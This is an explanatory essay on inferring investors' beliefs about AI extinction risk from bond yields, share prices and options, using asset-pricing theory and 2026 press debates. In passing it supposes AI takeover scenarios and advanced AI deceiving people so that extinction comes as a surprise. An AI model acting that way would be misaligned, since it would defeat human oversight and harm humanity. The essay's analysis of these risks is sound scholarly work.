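# Whether market prices can reveal beliefs about existential risk from AI

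## What a price can say about a belief, and why extinction is a special case

Economists often use market prices to estimate what investors expect. Central banks compare the yields on two kinds of government bond to estimate how much inflation investors expect, and newspapers quote betting odds as a candidate's chance of winning an election. The reasoning is that traders have a motive to be careful because they lose money when they act on mistaken beliefs, and that a price combines many traders' opinions into one public number.

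Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill all humans or permanently take control of the future from them. Estimates of this risk vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in Prospect, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". The article criticises the press for barely asking where such numbers come from.

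If investors held similar views, their trading might reveal them. Some prediction markets (exchanges for bets on future events) list questions about extinction, but no bet or other contract can pay its holder after AI has destroyed humanity. Anyone studying investors' beliefs about this risk therefore has to infer them from the prices of other things, such as bonds and shares.

### From a price to a probability

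This difficulty does not arise for a contract that pays $1 if a named party wins the next election and nothing if it loses. If the contract trades at 30 cents, an investor who gives the party a 40 per cent chance buys, because she expects to receive 40 cents on average. An investor who gives it a 20 per cent chance sells, because she expects to pay out only 20 cents on average. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two balance. Economists call the investor whose trades set the price at that point the marginal investor. At a price of 30 cents, the marginal investor thinks the party has about a 30 per cent chance of winning.

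A contract's price matches the probability traders give an event only if someone can settle the contract by an observed outcome (forecasters call this resolution), the losing side can pay, and the wait is short. When safe lending earns 5 per cent a year, a certain payment of $1 in ten years costs 61 cents today, so a $1 contract on an event ten years away with a 30 per cent chance would trade near 18 cents. This discount is easy to correct for, since anyone can look up the interest rate.

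The dollar must also be worth as much to its owner if the event happens as if it does not, which is harder to check. This is roughly true for most elections but not for disasters.

Hurricane bonds, a type of catastrophe bond, illustrate the problem. An insurer with many policies on a storm-prone coast sells the bond to investors, and a trustee keeps their money in safe assets. If no hurricane above a stated strength strikes during the term, the investors get their money back, with more interest than a safe bond would have paid. If one does strike, the insurer uses the money to pay its policyholders. The extra interest is in effect an insurance premium.

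Suppose that the insurer and the investors agree that the chance of such a hurricane is 2 per cent a year, and that the investors would lose their whole investment if it happened. Extra interest of $2 a year on each $100 would cover their average loss. The insurer may still agree to pay $4, because the $100 would arrive in the year when claims are heaviest and cash is hardest to find. The investors may refuse to risk a large sudden loss for less. A fund with holdings all over the world could absorb the loss more easily and might accept less than $4, so the mark-up depends on who the investors are. An observer who read the 4 per cent as a probability would conclude that the insurer and the investors think the hurricane is twice as likely as they actually do.

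Economists describe the mark-up with a quantity called the stochastic discount factor. It is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state (one way things could turn out), divided by that state's probability. In the hurricane example the factor is 2, so a claim to $1 costs twice its expected payout of 2 cents, or 4 cents. The factor can also fall below 1. If transformative AI (AI whose effect on living standards or survival is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution) made nearly everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less to them than it does now, so investors would pay little today for a claim to it. The factor is zero in a state where nobody can use the payment.

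The table applies this to five contracts. The figures are invented and leave out interest.

| The contract pays $1 if... | Probability that investors assign | Stochastic discount factor | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| a party wins an election | 30% | 1 | 30 cents |
| a hurricane strikes | 2% | 2 | 4 cents |
| AI makes nearly everyone rich | 10% | 0.5 | 5 cents |
| AI kills all humans | 1% | 0 | 0 |
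| AI kills all humans | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same price, although the beliefs behind them are very different. A contract on extinction would be worthless both to investors who think extinction is improbable and to those who think it is as likely as not.

The hurricane row has a milder version of the same problem. An outsider sees only the price of 4 cents, which could come from a belief of 2 per cent with a factor of 2, 4 per cent with a factor of 1, or 1 per cent with a factor of 4. This is an identification problem, because different beliefs would produce the same price. For hurricanes, the outsider can estimate the probability from long records of past storms without using the price, but there are no such records for an AI catastrophe.

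### Bonds, interest rates and shares

A bond is a loan that its owner can sell. The borrower promises fixed payments on fixed dates. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until the final payment. Prices and yields move in opposite directions. A promise of $100 in ten years costs about $61 when the yield is 5 per cent and about $56 when it is 6 per cent. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 5 to 6 per cent is 100 basis points. Yields on ten-year US Treasury bonds reached 5 per cent in September 2026, for the first time since 2023, as GlobalCapital reported in *If you thought AI was frightening*.

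The real interest rate is the yearly return on lending after inflation. If a bond yields 5 per cent and inflation is 3 per cent, the lender gains about 2 per cent in purchasing power. Most bonds do not adjust their payments for inflation, and since nobody knows future inflation, nobody can calculate the real rate on these bonds in advance. The US Treasury also issues Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield measures a real interest rate directly. Real rates matter here because they are the terms on which people exchange consumption now for consumption later, and people who doubt that they will be alive later may want different terms.

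Investors regard US Treasury bonds as safe because the government can raise taxes or create money to repay them. That ability protects lenders against default, but not against extinction, which would eliminate both lender and borrower.

A share is a claim on whatever profit a company has left after paying its workers, suppliers and lenders. Its price is harder to interpret than a bond's because it depends on forecasts of profit over decades, on interest rates and on how much investors will value money when the profits arrive. For example, when Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nearly a third of the 335-page filing dealt with risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning was already public when the shares began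 trading on 19 November, at 34 per cent above the price at which the company had sold them, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price that buyers paid combines a guess about Anthropic's future revenue with whatever they made of the warning, and nobody can separate the two from the price alone.

### Which catastrophes leave someone to be paid

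People use the word "existential" loosely in discussions of AI. At a business conference in Singapore in October 2026, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, founder of the Indian drug company Biocon, said that "the real existential threat is bioterrorism", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). An attack with an engineered virus could kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive, and banks and stock exchanges could reopen after a time. Whether a speaker means a disaster of this kind or human extinction matters a good deal for interpreting prices.

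Extinction is the death of all humans, after which nobody can collect on or value any asset. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, for instance if AI systems came to run the world and people could no longer overrule them. People might survive such a loss of control, but it is unclear whether they would still own anything or find a court to enforce a contract. A survivable catastrophe destroys much wealth or life but leaves people and at least some working markets.

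People can make and receive payments after a catastrophe only if it is survivable. An investor who expects a survivable catastrophe can buy assets that will hold their value or rise when it comes, and those purchases can move prices. Many of the dangers that professional investors mention are no worse than this. Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in September 2026 that society would probably do nothing until AI started killing people, and that this was going to happen, as reported in Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*. His forecast does not by itself imply extinction.

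### The true risk, the marginal investor's belief and the public's belief

The true risk is the chance that the catastrophe will happen, given how the technology develops and how companies and governments respond. Nobody can observe this risk, and Hubinger's figure is one informed person's estimate of it. Such estimates often cover several years, while interest rates are yearly, so economists convert the estimates into a hazard rate, the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A 10 per cent chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of slightly more than 1 per cent a year.

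The marginal investor's belief is what a price would reveal if an observer could remove every other influence on it. The public's belief is what people at large think, which researchers usually measure with surveys. These beliefs can differ greatly from each other and from the true risk. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if some survivable AI disaster occurs trades at 10 cents, and the stochastic discount factor is 1. The marginal investor then puts the chance of the disaster at 10 per cent. The average citizen might say 25 per cent in a survey, and the true risk might be 3 per cent or 60 per cent. The price would be the same in each case, because it changes only when somebody trades.

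Owning an asset does not amount to an opinion about AI either. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) estimates that about 44 per cent of the money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, depends on how well AI does. A saver whose pension is in such a fund has that exposure even if she has never thought about AI. Jensen himself was an early investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

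### What investors and columnists said in September 2026

The financial press took up the question in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. Journalists asked what investors thought of these events.

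Several answers amounted to indifference. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that whether a company might end civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios he worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. The reporters added that the danger might even help the companies, since governments and firms would have to spend money on AI to defend against it. They concluded that existential risk "is hard to hedge", meaning that investors can buy little that would offset the loss. GlobalCapital's leader writers asked how investors should price risk when the survival of humanity might be at stake, then advised bondholders to worry about inflation and government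 borrowing first.

Katie Martin, a Financial Times columnist, considered possible reasons for such calm in a piece published in Arabic as *كيف ينبغي للمستثمرين التحوط لمواجهة «كارثة الروبوتات»؟* ("How should investors hedge against the 'robot catastrophe'?"). She reported that fund managers tended to regard the warnings as an odd form of marketing, or as an excuse to gain time while the companies looked for ways to make a profit. But she also wrote that the danger might be real and impossible to hedge, since no safe asset would keep its value if everyone died. Investors might therefore believe the warnings and still have nothing useful to buy. A handful of quotations is too little evidence to show whether this is more common than disbelief, and the mood was not uniform. BNN Bloomberg reported that by 7 October existential risk was among the main subjects for investors and officials at two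 conferences in Singapore.

The most developed argument came from an Economist column that the Hindustan Times carried as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. The columnist gave two reasons why markets struggle with the danger. First, the threats from AI are new and poorly understood, whereas economists reserve the word "risk" for probabilities that someone can quantify. Neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know what it should cost, though more evidence could in principle reduce that difficulty. Second, there is little point in buying protection from people who will not be around to pay, and this would be true even if everyone knew the odds. The columnist added that in an AI takeover, the natural sellers of such insurance would be the AI systems themselves, since they would have won.

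The column was partly a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants people predicting catastrophe to back their predictions with trades. Cowen reasons that if the pessimists are right, signs of the coming disaster should begin to affect markets before it arrives, so those who had bought the right assets early could sell them at a profit while there was still time to spend it. Whether he is right depends on whether other investors would recognise the danger while markets were still working, and on how long markets would keep working after that.

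## What an extinction probability does to prices in theory

Cowen's advice to the pessimists assumes that a widely shared fear of catastrophe would affect prices. We can use economic theory to check this assumption for extinction. Suppose for now that all investors hold the same belief, and that they come to think extinction more likely. The prices of any two assets that pay on the same future date then fall in the same proportion. Both assets become cheaper relative to goods that people can consume today, which means that interest rates rise.

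### The pricing equation

Economists use one equation to price every kind of asset. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of how bond yields move when companies release AI models, give it for an asset that pays Y units of consumption on a single future date:

V = E[M × Y]

V is today's price, M is the stochastic discount factor, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

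Suppose that in ten years the world will be either prosperous or poor. An extra unit of consumption matters less to prosperous people, so M is lower in the prosperous state. A bond pays one unit in both states. A riskier claim pays two units in the prosperous state and half a unit in the poor one.

| State in ten years | Probability if extinction is impossible | Probability with a 10% extinction risk | M | Bond pays | Risky claim pays |
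|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 60% | 54% | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor | 40% | 36% | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extinct | 0% | 10% | 0 | nothing of use | nothing of use |

If extinction is impossible, the bond costs 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.1, or 0.86 units, and the same calculation gives 1.06 for the risky claim. The extinction risk lowers these prices to 0.774 and 0.954, a fall of exactly 10 per cent for both assets, even though only the bond is safe.

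In general, V equals the probability that humanity survives to the payment date, multiplied by the average of M × Y over the states in which it survives. The survival probability is the same multiplier for every claim on that date.

Finance textbooks usually rule out a discount factor, M, of zero. If M were zero in some state, an investor could get a claim that pays in that state for nothing, which looks like free money. Andrews and Farboodi allow M to be zero because they presume that human investors do not value payments made after human extinction.

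Describing extinction instead as a state in which consumption is zero gives the wrong answer. In most models, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero, so M would be infinite after extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) presents a model of AI shares that AI agents wrote to the specification of Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. The agents set consumption after extinction to zero, but in a preface he wrote himself, Chen says it is cleaner to treat it as undefined. The agents' price formulas still avoid an infinite M because they leave out the extinction states and multiply the terms for the remaining AI breakthrough states by the probability that the breakthrough does not cause extinction.

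### Assets that pay on the same date

The survival probability multiplies every price for a given date, so it cancels when one such price is divided by another. For example, suppose an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one mature in the same year. The ratio of their prices depends on how much inflation investors expect if humanity survives and how they feel about that inflation, but it does not depend on how likely they think survival is. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a test on bond data. If such a ratio moves, a change in the probability of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

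The cancellation requires investors' expectations for the worlds where humanity survives to stay the same. News that made extinction seem more likely would probably also change expected growth and inflation in those worlds, which would move the ratio. An unchanged ratio is compatible with any change in the extinction probability, however large.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that prices set by speculators would not reflect the risk of extinction, because extinction would leave neither assets nor owners. This is right about a contract on extinction and about the relative prices of claims that pay out on the same date, but not about the price of a later payment relative to an earlier one.

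Hanson's remark came in a discussion of smaller disasters. The economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang had built a model to infer, from American share returns, interest rates and other data, how likely investors think a sudden loss of capital is. The model gave a 57 per cent chance that a single shock would destroy at least 15 per cent of all capital within fifty years. Hanson extended their formula to larger losses and longer periods. It gave a chance of about 1.6 in 100,000 that a shock would destroy more than half of capital within two centuries. When he substituted a figure from other researchers that makes large disasters more common, the chance of losing more than half rose to 85 per cent, but the chance of losing 95 per cent or more was still one in a million. He then asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of an event that destroys 95 per cent of capital.

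The inference is weak for AI. The formula assumes that disasters of every size lie on one smooth curve, and Pindyck and Wang fitted that curve to shocks with an average loss of about 4 per cent. Hanson conceded in a later addition that the method would miss very big disasters if their distribution differed from that of small ones. An AI takeover could easily be such a disaster, since an attempt might either fail early with little damage or succeed completely. The frequency of 20 per cent losses would then be a poor guide to the probability of a takeover.

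### The price of waiting

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish first argued that interest rates should respond to extinction risk in a January 2023 forum post. In an academic paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they argued that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to speed up economic growth enormously or to kill everyone.

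In a simple example, someone is deciding whether to lend one unit of consumption for a year. She is impatient, so she values anything she receives next year 1 per cent less than the same thing now. She expects to be consuming 1 per cent more by then, so an extra unit will matter about 1 per cent less to her. She also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct by then. A unit next year is therefore worth about 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.97, of a unit today. She will lend only if the borrower promises at least about 1.03 units, a real interest rate of 3 per cent.

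Economists call the general version the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. With the hazard rate of extinction written as a separate term, it is

r = ρ + g/σ + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is the rate of impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and h is the hazard rate. σ (sigma) measures how readily people move consumption from one year to another in return for a better rate. When σ is low, people strongly prefer smooth consumption over time. If they expect to be richer later, they will want to borrow against their future income, and only a high interest rate will stop them. Chow and colleagues include existential risk in ρ, since a person who may not be alive next year behaves much like an impatient one. Keeping h separate makes its effect easier to see.

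Their benchmark sets ρ at 1 per cent, g at 1 per cent and σ at 1, which gives a real rate of 2 per cent. If h rises from zero to 1 per cent a year, the real rate rises to 3 per cent. The price of a bond that makes a single payment of one unit in twenty years then falls from about 0.67 to about 0.55, a drop of 18 per cent. This equals the probability of extinction within twenty years at that hazard rate, as the pricing equation implies. A one-year bond loses only about 1 per cent of its value. The twenty-year bond therefore becomes cheaper relative to the one-year bond, but the relative price of two bonds that both pay in twenty years doesn't change.

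Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30 per cent a year. Under the same benchmark, growth of 30 per cent would put the real rate at 31 per cent. That figure depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. Growth of 30 per cent adds 15 percentage points to the real rate if σ is 2, and 150 if it is 0.2. Each percentage point of the hazard rate adds one point to the real rate, whatever the value of σ.

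The 2023 draft uses δ (delta) where this account uses h. It introduces δ as the probability of death but then uses it in the equation as the probability of survival, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.

The one-for-one effect depends on the draft's explicit assumption that people's consumption stays on the same path when the risk appears. But people who feared extinction would try to consume more now, and might be able to if the economy built fewer factories and houses. Consumption would then be higher today and lower later, so g would fall and offset part of the rise in h. In the extreme case, where investment always earns 2 per cent however much of it there is, the interest rate could not rise at all. With the benchmark numbers, a hazard rate of 1 per cent would then reduce growth from 1 per cent to zero and leave the interest rate at 2 per cent. Most economists think returns on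 investment rise when capital becomes scarcer, so the effect on interest rates is probably between zero and one for one.

Chow and colleagues also test the result in several other families of models, including ones in which people cannot insure against losing their income, generations overlap, or people care about when they will learn their fate. Extinction risk raises interest rates in all of these. The effect of growth is less robust. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep appearing and there is always something worthwhile to buy with an extra dollar. In both cases an AI boom would not raise rates, but extinction risk still would. Extinction risk would fail to raise rates only if nobody, including professional investors, looked ahead.

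### Converting a forecast into a yield

For a ten-year forecast, h is the value that makes (1 − h)¹⁰ equal to the chance of surviving the decade. A 10 per cent risk leaves a survival chance of 0.9, so h is about 1.05 per cent. The table gives h for other forecasts, along with the effect on a ten-year bond under the benchmark values for impatience and growth.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Hazard rate per year | Ten-year real interest rate | Price today of one unit in ten years |
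|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.10% | about 2.1% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.05% | about 3.1% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.7% | about 9% | 0.41 |

An ordinary ten-year bond, unlike a contract on extinction, costs about twice as much when investors put the chance of extinction over the next decade at 1 per cent as when they put it at 50 per cent. If every investor shared Hubinger's view that this chance is more than 10 per cent, the theory implies that the ten-year real interest rate would be at least a percentage point higher than it would otherwise be.

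The risk may also be concentrated in particular years. Suppose investors think there is no risk of extinction for the next five years, a 10 per cent chance in the five years after that, and no risk from then on. The five-year rate would not change. The ten-year rate would rise by about 1.05 percentage points, the twenty-year rate by about 0.53 and the thirty-year rate by about 0.35, because a longer bond spreads the same total risk over more years. If investors feared extinction around a known date, yields would therefore peak for bonds that mature soon after the dangerous period. A belief that people had become more impatient would instead raise all yields together.

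### Catastrophes with survivors, and abundance

Chow and colleagues define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. Their definition excludes catastrophes that people survive, and the risk of some of these would move interest rates in the opposite direction from the risk of extinction.

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Barro built on work by Thomas Rietz in 1988 and tried to use the risk of disasters such as wars and depressions to explain why safe assets pay so little compared with shares. He counted 60 episodes in 35 countries during the twentieth century in which output per person fell by at least 15 per cent. On average, a country had a 1.7 per cent chance of entering such a disaster each year, and output per person fell by 29 per cent. A bond that still pays during such a collapse provides money when people badly need it, so investors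 who fear a collapse will bid up the price of safe bonds, which lowers their yield.

A small extension of the Ramsey rule covers this case. If q is the yearly probability of a disaster and m is the value of the bond's payment in the disaster relative to its value in an ordinary year, the safe rate changes by about q × (1 − m). In extinction m is zero, so the rate rises by q. If a disaster halves everyone's consumption and the bond pays in full, an extra unit of consumption is worth twice as much as usual (with σ at 1), so m is 2. A 1 per cent yearly chance of such a disaster lowers the rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while the same chance of extinction raises it to 3 per cent.

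So the worse a disaster is, the more it lowers the safe rate, unless it leaves no survivors, in which case the risk raises the rate. In practice the effect reverses before a disaster is that severe, because governments rarely pay their debts in full after a catastrophe. If the bond in this example paid less than half of what it promised, m would be below 1 and the disaster risk would raise the rate. In Barro's data, holders of American government bills gained 9.3 per cent a year after adjusting for deflation between 1929 and 1932, while shareholders lost 16.5 per cent a year. But in Germany between 1914 and 1918, high inflation meant that holders of bills lost 15.6 per cent a year.

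An AI takeover that left people alive but cancelled their property would also raise the rate. The survivors might be desperate for an extra unit of consumption, so M could be very high, but the bond would pay them nothing, just as it would after extinction. A takeover could affect relative prices differently from extinction, though. If the new regime honoured some claims and cancelled others, or if people could keep land and tools by holding on to them, investors who feared a takeover would pay more for the assets they expected to keep than for bonds.

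Andrews and Farboodi point out that M would also be zero in a post-scarcity economy, where AI makes everything so plentiful that nobody needs an extra unit of anything. Their model has a single uncertain date after which financial assets no longer matter to anyone, and prices before that date are the same whether it brings extinction or unlimited consumption. An investor certain of extinction in 2040 and one certain of unlimited consumption in 2040 would both pay nothing for a bond that matures in 2050.

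| What investors come to expect | Does a safe bond pay? | Value of an extra unit to those alive | Safe real rate | Relative prices of claims on the same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to receive it | None | Rises | No change |
| Survivable catastrophe, debts honoured | Yes | High | Falls | Assets that pay in the disaster gain |
| Survivable catastrophe, heavy default | In part | High | Falls or rises, depending on the default | Assets that still pay gain |
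| Takeover, all property cancelled | No | Possibly high | Rises | No change |
| Takeover, some property honoured | Depends on the regime | Possibly high | Rises if bonds are cancelled | Whatever owners can keep gains |
| Post-scarcity | Yes | None | Rises | No change |

### Why one interest rate fits many beliefs

The Ramsey rule turns a set of beliefs into an interest rate, but inferring beliefs from a rate runs into an identification problem because different beliefs can imply the same rate. With σ at 1, a real rate of 3 per cent is consistent with investors who expect growth of 1 per cent and put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent a year. It is also consistent with investors who see no extinction risk and either expect growth of 2 per cent, or expect growth of 1 per cent and are more impatient. A rate of 2 per cent could come from investors who expect no growth and put the risk of extinction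 at 1 per cent a year, so a lower rate does not show that investors see no risk.

Looking at bonds of more maturities does not solve this. In one version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the yearly hazard rate and the expected growth rate are the same at all distant dates. Each then raises interest rates by a constant amount across those dates, so the yield curve cannot separate growth from hazard. Its shape can in principle reveal uncertainty about growth, which lowers rates, and lowers them more for payments further in the future. Under the assumption Andrews and Farboodi use to put numbers on their results, which corresponds to σ at one half, a rise of one percentage point in rates could mean an extra half point of yearly growth or an extra point of yearly extinction risk. A hump like the one described above would help only if investors expected the danger to pass, and a temporary boom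 could produce a similar hump.

Uncertainty about growth has a negligible effect on the interest rate in ordinary times, but that might change if AI arrives. People who do not know whether they will be rich or poor save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. In Chow and colleagues' formula, with σ at 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. If growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, the reduction is 0.02 of a point. If AI made investors uncertain enough to expect a typical difference of 20 points, the reduction would be 2 points, enough to offset the rise caused by a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year.

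The growth term also depends on whose growth is measured. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". For a bond's price, the relevant growth is in the consumption of the people who buy the bond. Caleb Maresca of New York University builds a model on this distinction (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In his main calculations, AI raises growth from 2 per cent to 11 per cent, yet the safe rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little or even lose. Because they expect to be poorer, they want to save. If Maresca is right, a low safe rate is compatible with a belief in transformative AI, and it could also mask some fear of extinction.

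Different kinds of catastrophe can also have offsetting effects on the safe rate. Suppose investors put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent, half of it extinction and half a disaster that halves consumption while bonds still pay. In the example with σ at 1, extinction adds one point to the safe rate and the survivable disaster subtracts one, so the rate stays at 2 per cent. With other assumptions, extinction has to make up a larger share of the risk before rates rise. In Chen's model, an AI breakthrough that people survive reduces the typical investor's consumption by a quarter, and investors are risk-averse enough that an extra unit of consumption is then worth about 3.2 times as much, so the safe rate would rise only if more than two thirds of such breakthroughs ended in extinction.

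Information from outside the bond market can narrow the possibilities. Impatience probably changes slowly, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in rates. Professional forecasters publish their expectations of long-run growth, and Chow and colleagues use such surveys to estimate how rates respond to growth. A researcher could subtract that response from the interest rate and treat the remainder as a sign of h. But the remainder would also include any error in the estimate of σ and any gap between the forecasts and the growth that the marginal investor expects. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade adds about 105 basis points, which might stand out against these errors. A 1 per cent chance adds 10 basis points, and if σ is 1, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between forecast and expected growth would be enough to hide it.

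## Whose beliefs a price carries, and whether people who expect extinction would trade on it

The examples so far assumed that all investors share the same belief about extinction. Real investors disagree, and prices, unlike polls, give more weight to the beliefs of wealthier investors because they can trade more. A billionaire who decides to sell bonds has far more of them to sell than a bus driver does. Some people who expect extinction may also see no reason to trade on that belief, and their belief then has no effect on prices, however rich they are.

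### Consumption shares as weights

Suppose people have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. (This is the case in which σ is 1 in the Ramsey rule.) A person who can borrow and lend freely then plans next year's consumption as

c′ = c × β × s / q

Here c is her consumption this year, β (beta) is a patience factor slightly below 1, s is the chance she gives humanity of surviving the year, and q is today's price of a bond that pays one unit next year. If two people consume the same amount now, and one is certain of survival while the other puts it at 95 per cent, the second plans to consume 5 per cent less next year. Adding up everyone's plans, and requiring the total to match what the economy will produce, gives the bond price:

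q = β × (C / C′) × S

C and C′ are total consumption this year and next. S is the average survival probability, with each person's belief weighted by her share of this year's consumption. The hazard rate in the Ramsey rule likewise becomes a consumption-weighted average.

Suppose 40 per cent of people, who account for 5 per cent of consumption, expect an extinction hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, and everyone else expects none. The average expected hazard rate is 2 per cent across people but 0.25 per cent when weighted by consumption, and the real interest rate rises only by the weighted average, a quarter of a percentage point. If the worried group were instead 5 per cent of people with 40 per cent of consumption, the average across people would be 0.25 per cent and the real interest rate would rise by 2 percentage points.

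*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) has a similar result for an economy whose members hold different beliefs. An outsider who wrongly assumed that they all agreed would infer the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities from prices. For extinction, the right weights are shares of consumption, which can differ from shares of wealth because someone who expects a short future spends a larger part of what she owns. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010), a general treatment of disagreement among investors, also uses logarithmic utility to get explicit formulas for the riskless interest rate. It proves that everyone in such a market prefers her own consumption plan to anyone else's. In the example, the worried group would think the others were saving for a future that may never come, and the others would think the worried group was wasting its money.

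If the risk is small and everyone has the same σ, the weights are about the same whatever the value of σ. If σ differs between people, the beliefs of those who shift their spending more readily get more weight, and the beliefs of someone who cannot or will not change her spending get none.

The weights also change over time. The worried group spends more now and has less later, so if humanity survives for ten years, the group's share of consumption falls from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, and its effect on the interest rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15 percentage points. This happens even if 5 per cent a year was the correct hazard rate and humanity was lucky to survive.

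### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen doubts that the people who warn of extinction are trading on their beliefs. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he suggested that they should bet against some markets or on larger price swings. Several of them had told him at a conference in Berkeley that extinction would come as a complete surprise because advanced AI would be good at deception. Cowen replied that they were in effect predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would ever persuade another marginal investor. He asked why they hold the view now if the next twenty years of evidence will persuade nobody else.

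Cowen made the proposal more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), where he suggested that people who fear AI spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. When that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a large fall. Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who thought that betting against shares would be a terrible idea if AI made the economy boom, as he considered most likely, and pointless if AI killed everyone, as he thought it might. With put options, the most Chivers could lose is what he paid for them. Cowen thinks that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm, when the owner could sell the options at a profit.

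According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, people usually answer Cowen by saying either that they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or that nobody can trade on such an event. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic. Some recommended options that pay if the stock market rises fast. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might then cause extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for them that their position was so hard to distinguish from optimism. Cowen does not accept share purchases as evidence, since shares tend to earn a normal return even for someone who bought them for the wrong reasons.

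Put options would not test a belief in extinction either. Suppose $10,000 of options pays $200,000 if share prices collapse within the year. Buying them pays off on average for anyone who puts the chance of a collapse above 5 per cent. Suppose someone thinks sudden extinction is quite likely, but sees only a 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster that frightens investors and leaves her alive. She should not buy the options, while someone who thinks AI is harmless but AI shares are overpriced should. Cowen can infer from a refusal to buy that a person doubts there will be a crash she can profit from, but not that she privately expects AI to turn out fine.

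His argument about persuasion is stronger, because alarming events would probably convince some people. But an investor who becomes convinced that AI is powerful and dangerous may still want to own shares, for the reason Yglesias gives, so the worry could spread without share prices falling.

### Borrowing to spend now

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish issued a similar challenge in their January 2023 forum post. They argued that anyone who thought AI would arrive much sooner than interest rates implied could borrow now or bet that long-term rates would rise.

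In their extreme example of borrowing, someone thinks humanity has a 50 per cent chance of being extinct next year and expects her income to stay the same otherwise. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be there to repay. Borrowing looks attractive to her at any rate below 100 per cent.

Someone who borrows because she expects extinction benefits as soon as she spends the money. If she is wrong, she must repay the loan with interest from an income no larger than before. She needs a lender who expects to be repaid, but other investors never have to agree with her. It also makes no difference whether the catastrophe is sudden or gradual. Some pessimists have arranged a private version of this loan, in which a sceptic pays them now and they repay more later if the world survives.

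People who expect extinction may want to borrow and spend now, but the obvious obstacle is finding a lender. In the comments on the post *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information), one reader pointed out that nobody offers unsecured loans for consumption with most of the money due after fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. Student loans come closest, but they have to be spent on education. People with savings don't need a lender, because they can sell their bonds and spend the proceeds. Credit limits therefore matter most for people with few assets, who have little influence on prices anyway.

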